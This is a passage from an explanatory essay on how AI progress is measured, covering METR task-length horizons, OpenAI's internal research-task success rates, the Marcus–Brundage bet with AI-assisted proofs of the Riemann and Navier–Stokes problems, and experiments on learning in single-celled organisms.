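Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and r is the factor by which the odds change each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the odds are 1 to 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the required reliability matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes about 3.4 doublings, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 over 3.4 doublings, which makes r about two-thirds. The formula then gives these predictions:

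| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it fails at a fair number of short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones. If each doubling of task length had halved the odds of success, the same 50% horizon would have come with an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. Someone who can check the work and throw away failures may care most about the 50% figure, but anyone who has to rely on the work needs the 80% figure or a stricter one.

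The percentages are also averages over different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help with only some of its failures.

### The latest horizons and the longest tasks

Horizons grew so fast in 2026 that METR ran short of tasks hard enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. It had few very long tasks, and Cotra, who works there, says that the times humans would need for them were more often guesses. Her colleague David Rein called the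 measurement "extremely noisy", according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These numbers are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. At that rate, task length would grow from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in a little over six months, which is consistent with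 OpenAI's release of Astra in September.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. In one, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Developers can train a model on code and mathematics by having a program check each solution and rewarding the correct ones. They can't check the choice of a research question this way, or can do so only years later. Mollick's trials point to the same weakness, although he and METR used very different methods.

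### OpenAI's figures for its own research

METR writes or selects its tasks for testing, while OpenAI has published figures for work its own researchers wanted done. *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November according to Infobae (2026), estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI's research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
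|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents of October did better on the longer tasks than the agents of March did on tasks half as long. But OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and writing that code, and monitoring made up a quarter of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 38.5%. If monitoring then rose to half of the tasks, the same agents would have a success rate of 52%. But researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder tasks, which would hide some of its improvement.

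If the two rows stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's kind of curve to both points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates from two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. They suggest that the agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but that the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed.

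*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between the charts and practice is growing. He bases this on the 80% horizon, which he estimates at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

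Part of this gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as five hours in METR's suite could then take half an hour for someone who knows the code. Even a factor of ten would not explain a 33-fold difference, so Naam is probably right that real work is harder for AI than a benchmark task of the same length. But his long horizons are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, so they don't show that METR's measured values were wrong by that much.

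OpenAI's breakdown by type of work resembles METR's findings on judgment. Agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

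People also supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training said every central idea came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, Infobae reports.

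### Why tasks may not add up to a job

The length of a task is less of an obstacle to AI models than it was, but a job is more than a series of tasks. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs, some of them very large. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt. The existing program makes clear what the result should do, whereas an employee often has to find that out from colleagues who may disagree or change their minds.

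METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, including that none of its tasks involves other agents and very few penalize a single mistake. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong. A long horizon isn't sufficient for much computer work, but it is close to necessary, because a system that couldn't complete self-contained tasks could hardly do a job made up partly of them.

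Errors accumulate when each step depends on the last. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project gets through all ten only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This assumes that nobody notices a failed step. In practice, an agent can run its program, see the error message and try again, and METR's long tasks already require such recovery. The calculation is more realistic when the agent cannot tell that something is wrong, as with the websites that Mollick had to reject.

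Employers need to know how consistently a system answers correctly. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in one test that used real spreadsheets and reports. On the other 37.5%, at least one attempt was wrong, and an analyst who asked each question only once would not know which questions those were.

The tasks AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up the whole job. If agents instantly did the work that fills 80% of a researcher's week, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so the researcher could do at most five times as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same effect at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold back research as they take up more of people's time. Five times the output would be an enormous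 economic gain, but the system would still not meet the charter's requirement of being "highly autonomous". OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities and assess the results.

Two independent studies from 2026 tested models on something closer to whole pieces of work. In one, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met it, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of capability (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This is the most direct evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 cannot simply take over skilled jobs. But Epoch is only one employer, and a model that falls short of its standard may still do much of the work usefully.

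The other study, by METR, used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further improvement of 1%, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to make their own improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI was cheaper than people only on budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. On larger budgets, people achieved more. The models ran out of good ideas before people did, even though they had an automatic score to work towards. However, they were older than Astra, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

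Human employees also make mistakes, and managers check their work, so it would be unfair to require a machine to work unsupervised. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. All but one preferred the new model. They may have favored their own company's product, and they were choosing an assistant whose work they would direct. But the result shows that AI can be more useful to a team than another employee without doing that employee's whole job. Companies can also reorganize work so that people still make the decisions and deal with clients while agents do the rest.

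### Whether leaving out physical and social work makes the criterion too easy

The charter does not exclude manual work, so a system that only operates computers would have to outperform people at enough other work to make up "most" of the total. Mollick's criterion is much easier to meet in this respect. It is too easy for predicting employment, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

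Chen and colleagues' example of Stephen Hawking is a good reason to leave physical skill out of a test of intelligence. Social skill is different, because dealing with people takes intelligence. A negotiator has to work out what the other side will accept, and a teacher has to notice that a pupil has misunderstood. Much of this work happens by email or video, so a test of computer work could include it. A test without it would omit finding customers and keeping them satisfied, which Mollick did not let the model attempt in his business trial.

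In another respect, his criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires a system to match most experts at most intellectual tasks. Chen and colleagues reject this kind of standard because no individual person meets it. Fable 5.2 can therefore fall short of it and still be competent at a wider range of computer work than any one person.

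## A bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. Marcus bet against it. They wanted a test that they could not adjust afterwards, whereas Mollick chose his own criterion for AGI and judged the results himself. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

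### The terms of the bet

If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Normally, nobody would take Brundage's side at these odds without expecting to win at least 91% of the time. But both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The odds are therefore only a rough sign of Brundage's confidence. At one point, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

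Four of the tasks need abilities that ordinary adults have, two need expert abilities, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The difficulty varies because the list draws on two of Marcus's earlier essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

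The mix of tasks makes the bet harder for Brundage than "eight out of ten" suggests. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks, and could also turn mathematical proofs into computer code, would have only seven successes. For the eighth, it would have to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-worthy discovery. Hardly anyone achieves any of these, and a reader commented under the bet that they verge on superintelligence. A win for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a loss with seven successes would be weak evidence against it.

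A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the outcome. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They must judge what is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

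### Where the tasks stand

The table gives a provisional verdict on each task as of early December 2026. "Untested" means the evidence listed does not measure the task itself.

| Task | Best evidence | Status | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, explain the characters and the twist, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | In 2025, GPT-5 earned 4 of 10 points for working memory, which included questions about a film | Untested | Ordinary viewers |
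| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing, on tasks such as proofreading several pages | Untested | Ordinary readers |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without invented facts | GPT-5 earned nothing for avoiding invented facts, but Mollick no longer considered them the main problem in November 2026 | Arguable | Obituary editors and fact-checkers |
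| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and wait for the player | Arguable | Experienced players |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases | Mollick's remark about invented facts concerned other kinds of work | Untested | Senior lawyers |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Models rebuilt 17 of 25 existing programs perfectly in at least one attempt | Arguable | Software testers and the intended users |
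| Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction with almost no human help | Experienced users still found AI prose weak in November 2026, though some disagreed | Unmet | Literary critics who do not know who wrote the books |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with almost no human help | The complaints about prose are only indirect evidence about scripts | Untested | Screenwriters and directors |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries with almost no human help | AI systems produced proofs of famous mathematical problems, in some cases with substantial human guidance | Arguable | Specialists in the field |
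| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI agents have converted very long proofs and a reference work of thousands of pages | Met | Experts in formal proof and in each subject |

The verdict on books relies on opinion. A Thanksgiving 2026 round-up in the thezvi newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. She found it very hard to get good prose from them, though Astra did best. But Dan Hendrycks thought Google's Gemini Neon was great at writing. None of these opinions came from a blind comparison with human authors.

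In the same round-up's example for the programming task, Eli Tyre built software over two months with 70 hours of his own screen time. Claude Fable estimated that the work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000. That is impressive if even roughly right, but the model made the estimate itself, and the bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs.

### Turning proofs into code

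Mathematicians mostly do the last task in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from a few basic axioms. Users can build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that experts have checked.

Lean guarantees only that the code proves what the code states. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how a translation can go wrong. If the code says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could then prove it. Anyone who relies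 on a Lean proof therefore has to check four things:

1. The code states the intended theorem.
2. The whole of it compiles, which means that Lean can process it without errors.
3. The proof is a proof of that statement and not of a similar one.
4. The kernel accepts the proof.

AI progressed quickly on this task in 2026. The mathematician Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that using AI to convert a paper was still far from trivial in February. Within a month, he and his collaborators had converted two of their own papers, and more than a dozen colleagues have since done the same. In August, Claude converted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics for it, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents built by the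 start-up Axiom have converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry.

Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. A system now has to convert 20 papers from different areas without failure, and the papers may use little that is missing from existing formal libraries. The Fermat proof relied on far more material outside those libraries than the task allows, and it took 13 million lines, several times the size of Mathlib. The judges have to assess feasibility, so "met" is a reasonable verdict even without the 20-paper trial.

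A perfect score is still hard to get, because one wrongly stated theorem would spoil it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Axiom's agents also converted the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, into Lean. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good" at proving theorems but fear that converting everything in a hurry would do lasting damage.

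### The Navier–Stokes problem

If AI is still poor at writing books and screenplays, Brundage's eighth success has to be a discovery. The main candidates come from mathematics, and two of them concern the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each.

Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with some quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. The work had begun only a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*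 describes how about 10,000 agents, using an unreleased model, worked autonomously under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean version. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The machine check therefore supports the result but does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

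There is also disagreement about which problem OpenAI solved. Its proof uses forcing, an outside push on the fluid. Scientific American reports that the Clay Institute's wording permits this, but that many experts had imagined a fluid without forcing, and some may call the solution a loophole. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to prove that the same breakdown occurs without forcing. When Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* later that month, nobody outside their team had checked the proof, and they had not released a numerical certificate that it depends on.

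How much people contributed to OpenAI's proof is also disputed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on the problem privately with help from AI models. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck would not say whether the new model was trained on user data, which might have included the pair's prompts. If the model learned from those prompts, people supplied more of the ideas than the week of autonomous work suggests.

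### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many there are below any given number, but the true count strays above and below the estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of these deviations depends on the zeros of a certain function, meaning the inputs that make it equal zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts. Riemann's hypothesis is that for every zero, apart from a well-understood set, the first part is one-half. If so, the count strays from the estimate as little as possible. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking examples could never prove it.

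On the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so all of them would have to have missed any error.

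On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which Claude had written under their direction. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it by computer the next day, and Andrew Sutherland's checks at MIT were also favourable, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

People have confirmed much less of the proof by reading it. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that, according to Sernau's team, no mathematician has read even the short version in full. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of the ideas with the help of several AI models, but some of its steps still lack a readable proof. The Clay Institute has not recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business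 Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

The lack of a human reading of the proof is little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. The lack of a reading matters more for the bet, because nobody can judge whether a proof shifts a paradigm without knowing which of its ideas are new. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The length of the original code does not show that the proof contains either. According to an analysis that ITHome describes, the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked.

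Alpöge himself contributed substantially. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps, including the right length for a long chain of mathematical transformations. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Anthropic reported that a request to Claude about the hypothesis earlier in the year had led only to a lesser result about the same function. Alpöge's guidance may explain the improvement, but so may a better model, since his announcement did not say which version of Claude he used.

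Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI. Experts are still checking it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the proof is correct, a person could also solve the problem without AI.

### Whether these proofs count as discoveries

The Riemann proof is important enough for the bet, but the judges would have to interpret "little or no human involvement" loosely enough to allow for Alpöge's choice of method. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needed less guidance, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would also have to decide whether a proof can be a "scientific" discovery.

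An OpenAI result announced in October is closer to physics. It proves that the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The result is hard to describe as paradigm-shifting. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, calls it a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

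The terms also rule out using ten completely separate systems, and the evidence so far comes from several different ones. Astra learned the games, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Claude worked on Riemann. A single system might do well on all ten tasks, but these separate successes do not show that it would. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

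### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts, which means demanding something new whenever a machine does what they had asked for. Critics could face that accusation over the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote after the announcement that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign. Anyone who agreed beforehand and now says that the proof only shows skill at mathematics should explain the change.

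On the bet, Marcus has a good defence. When he replied to Huang in September 2026, he cited the same ten tasks he had published 20 months earlier. The amendments do not all favour him either, since one requires New York Times quality for obituaries but another makes the mathematics easier. But three of the tasks were so difficult from the start that he had little need to raise the standard later.

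Critics can also answer that a machine's success sometimes exposes a bad test. That answer is fair if the test would be flawed whether or not the machine passed. For example, ELIZA nearly tied with GPT-4o in Jones and Bergen's Turing-test experiments, which would be a reason to distrust the test even if GPT-4.5 had failed it. But if someone's only objection to a test is that a machine has passed it, nothing a machine did could change their mind.

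Marcus and Brundage guard against this better than most. They set a deadline, a required number of successes and an approximate budget, and said in advance what eight successes would mean. But they did not say what seven would mean, and they gave the judges broad discretion to interpret phrases such as "Pulitzer-caliber".

A stricter version of the book task might begin with both sides naming the jurors. A third party draws the subjects of the books only after the developers hand over the finished system, so that nobody can train the system on them. An observer records all human help. The jurors read the system's books mixed with recent prize finalists, without knowing which are which, and the system passes if they rank its books above an agreed share of the human ones. Some professional writers do the same assignments, to show how many people would pass. Each side also writes down beforehand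 what it will conclude from a pass and from a failure.

The two Millennium problems show the value and limits of exact wording. Mathlib contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it, so nobody could argue afterwards about what he had to prove. The Navier–Stokes problem also had an official wording, but it allowed a kind of solution that many experts did not have in mind. A fixed criterion stops either side from changing the test later, but it settles their dispute only if they agreed beforehand that it measures the right thing.

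## What single-celled organisms can do

Some researchers who reject the claims made for GPT-6 Astra reply that current AI systems lack abilities that even a single cell has. That comparison depends on what cells have done in experiments, which is easy to overstate because the results are often described in words normally used for people, such as when a slime mould "solves" a maze or a pond organism "decides" to swim away. A process much simpler than human solving or deciding can often produce the same result.

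### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that most bacteria are too small to detect a difference in a chemical's concentration between their two ends, so they compare concentrations over time.

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot until it points in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that the average run lasts about one second, the average tumble lasts a tenth of a second, and the average change of direction in thin liquid is 68 degrees.

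The cell cannot steer. A tumble leaves it pointing in a largely random direction, and jostling by water molecules can turn it by up to 90 degrees during ten seconds of swimming. A nutrient affects only the timing of the tumbles. The cell tumbles less often while the nutrient's concentration is rising, so runs toward more of the nutrient last longer.

In this invented example, a cell swims at 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. The concentration is 100 units where the cell starts and rises by one unit for every 35 micrometres towards the source.

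| Time | Movement | Angle between its course and the source | Concentration at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 s | Runs | 180° (directly away) | 99.0 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 s | Tumbles and turns by 68° | | 99.0 |
| 1.1 to 2.1 s | Runs | 112° | 98.6 |
| 2.1 to 2.2 s | Tumbles and turns by another 68° | | 98.6 |
| 2.2 to 5.2 s | Runs for three seconds, because the concentration is rising | 44° | 100.8 |

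The cell ends up 27 micrometres closer to the source than it started. If the last run had also lasted one second, the cell would have ended up 23 micrometres farther away. The turns were random, so the cell's progress came entirely from the length of that run.

To respond to a rise, the cell needs some trace of the earlier concentration. It keeps this trace in its receptors, the proteins that detect the nutrient, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*:

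1. Nutrient molecules bind to the receptors, which makes an attached enzyme, CheA, less active.
2. CheA normally adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then makes the flagella turn clockwise. With less CheA activity, the cell tumbles less.
3. Over the next few seconds, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical units called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them active again.
4. If the concentration falls, the receptors become too active, and the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups.

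Each receptor has four or five places for methyl groups. Because these groups change more slowly than the nutrient binds, they reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago. A simplified formula shows how the comparison works:

activity = 50 − (c − m)

Here *c* is the current concentration and *m* is the concentration to which the methyl groups have adjusted. When both are 100, the activity is 50 and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. If *c* rises to 102, the activity drops to 48 and the cell tumbles less often. If *c* then stays at 102 and *m* closes half the remaining gap every second, the activity returns to 49, then 49.5, then 49.75. The cell soon tumbles as often as before, even though there is more food around it. The real system responds even to a change of about one part in a thousand in the number of receptors with a nutrient molecule attached, according to *An Agent-Based Model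 of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

The bacteria drift towards food because they move in a random walk with longer runs in the right direction. They need no information about where the source is. Each bacterium has a memory, but it holds only one quantity for a few seconds and then resets, which erases the effect of earlier experience. This is more like an eye adjusting to bright light than like learning.

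Some bacteria may learn from past conditions and store memories across generations, according to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*. The mechanism could be quite simple. A dividing bacterium passes its proteins to both daughter cells, so if past conditions changed those proteins, the effect could outlast the original cell.

### Escape and habituation in *Stentor*

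*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long. It anchors itself in a pond and sweeps food into its mouth with rows of tiny hairs called cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he repeatedly squirted *Stentor roeseli* with a red powder, it bent away, changed the beat of its cilia, contracted onto its anchor and finally detached and swam off. His account lost credibility after two researchers could not reproduce this in 1967, but they had used another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which readily swims away regardless of what is done to it.

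Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species. Jennings's powder rarely had any effect, so they used a needle to release pulses of tiny plastic beads near each cell. They filmed 70 cells and found the following:

- 44 cells detached, and every one of them had contracted first.
- 30 of those 44 had also bent away or changed the beat of their cilia.
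- 44 cells, not all of them the same ones, both contracted and showed one of the milder responses. In 40 of these, the milder response came first.

Few cells went through the whole series, but the order of the responses is too consistent to be chance. Dexter and colleagues call this a form of sequential decision-making, in which the organism "changes its mind". A simpler explanation is that irritation builds up inside the cell and each response has its own threshold, so the cell bends at a low level and contracts at a higher one. The beads came in a solution of sodium azide, a poison, and Dexter and colleagues could not rule out that the cells were reacting to its buildup.

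They also examined how a cell "chooses" between contracting again and leaving. The share of cells still attached after *k* contractions was close to (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.50, so about half remained attached after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. This is the pattern expected if every cell tossed a fair coin after each contraction, which requires no memory of earlier contractions. If each contraction had made leaving more likely, most cells would have held on at first and then left in quick succession.

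The coin appears fair only because that calculation includes just the 44 cells that detached and leaves out those still attached when observation ended. According to the published list of responses, the 70 cells contracted about 170 times in total, so a contraction led to detachment about one time in four. Excluding one cell that contracted 20 times after a single pulse raises the figure to 29%.

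The evidence for learning is better in *Stentor coeruleus*. This species contracts when someone taps its dish, but responds less and less as the taps continue. This weakening of a response to a repeated harmless stimulus is called habituation. It helps the cell, which cannot feed while contracted. Exhaustion does not explain it, because a habituated cell still contracts after a stronger tap.

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a study from Harvard, measured habituation to repeated taps. A small piston tapped each dish from below 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. After a rest of one to five hours, it tapped the dish another 60 times. The researchers tested 100 cells under each of 12 combinations of interval and rest, which gave 144,000 responses.

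| Interval between taps | Taps until the response had fallen about halfway | Initial response after an hour's rest, compared with the first session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.0 | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 11.8 | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 13.1 | 33% |

To habituate as the table shows, the cells need at least two processes working at different speeds. In each process, a tap adds to some substance or chemical change that makes contraction less likely, and the level falls again during a rest. If the cells had only one such process, which is the simplest mechanism, widely spaced taps would build up less of the substance or change, and the cells would recover sooner from them than from closely spaced taps, but the table shows that they recover later.

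The second session supports this. After an hour's rest, cells tapped once a minute needed 36% fewer taps to show the same proportional fall in response. One of the paper's referees had long suspected that such faster relearning was only incomplete recovery. The Harvard researchers therefore compared how quickly the response was falling in each session when cells were equally likely to contract. The speed still differed, so some trace of the first session was affecting the second, and the referee accepted the result as strong. In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Marshall explains many of the known results with a model whose parts change at different speeds.

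Researchers at UC San Francisco have identified some of the molecules involved in Stentor's learning. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) compares them to the machinery of human neurons, and Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* names calcium signals and the enzyme CaMKII. However, the research paper, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that drugs that block protein production made the cells habituate faster, the opposite of their effect in animals. Cells also use calcium for many things besides learning, including contraction, so its presence in both Stentor and neurons is weak evidence that they learn by the same mechanism.

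### Mazes, railways and cold spells

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can grow as large as a rug. It consists of a network of tubes through which fluid pulses back and forth.

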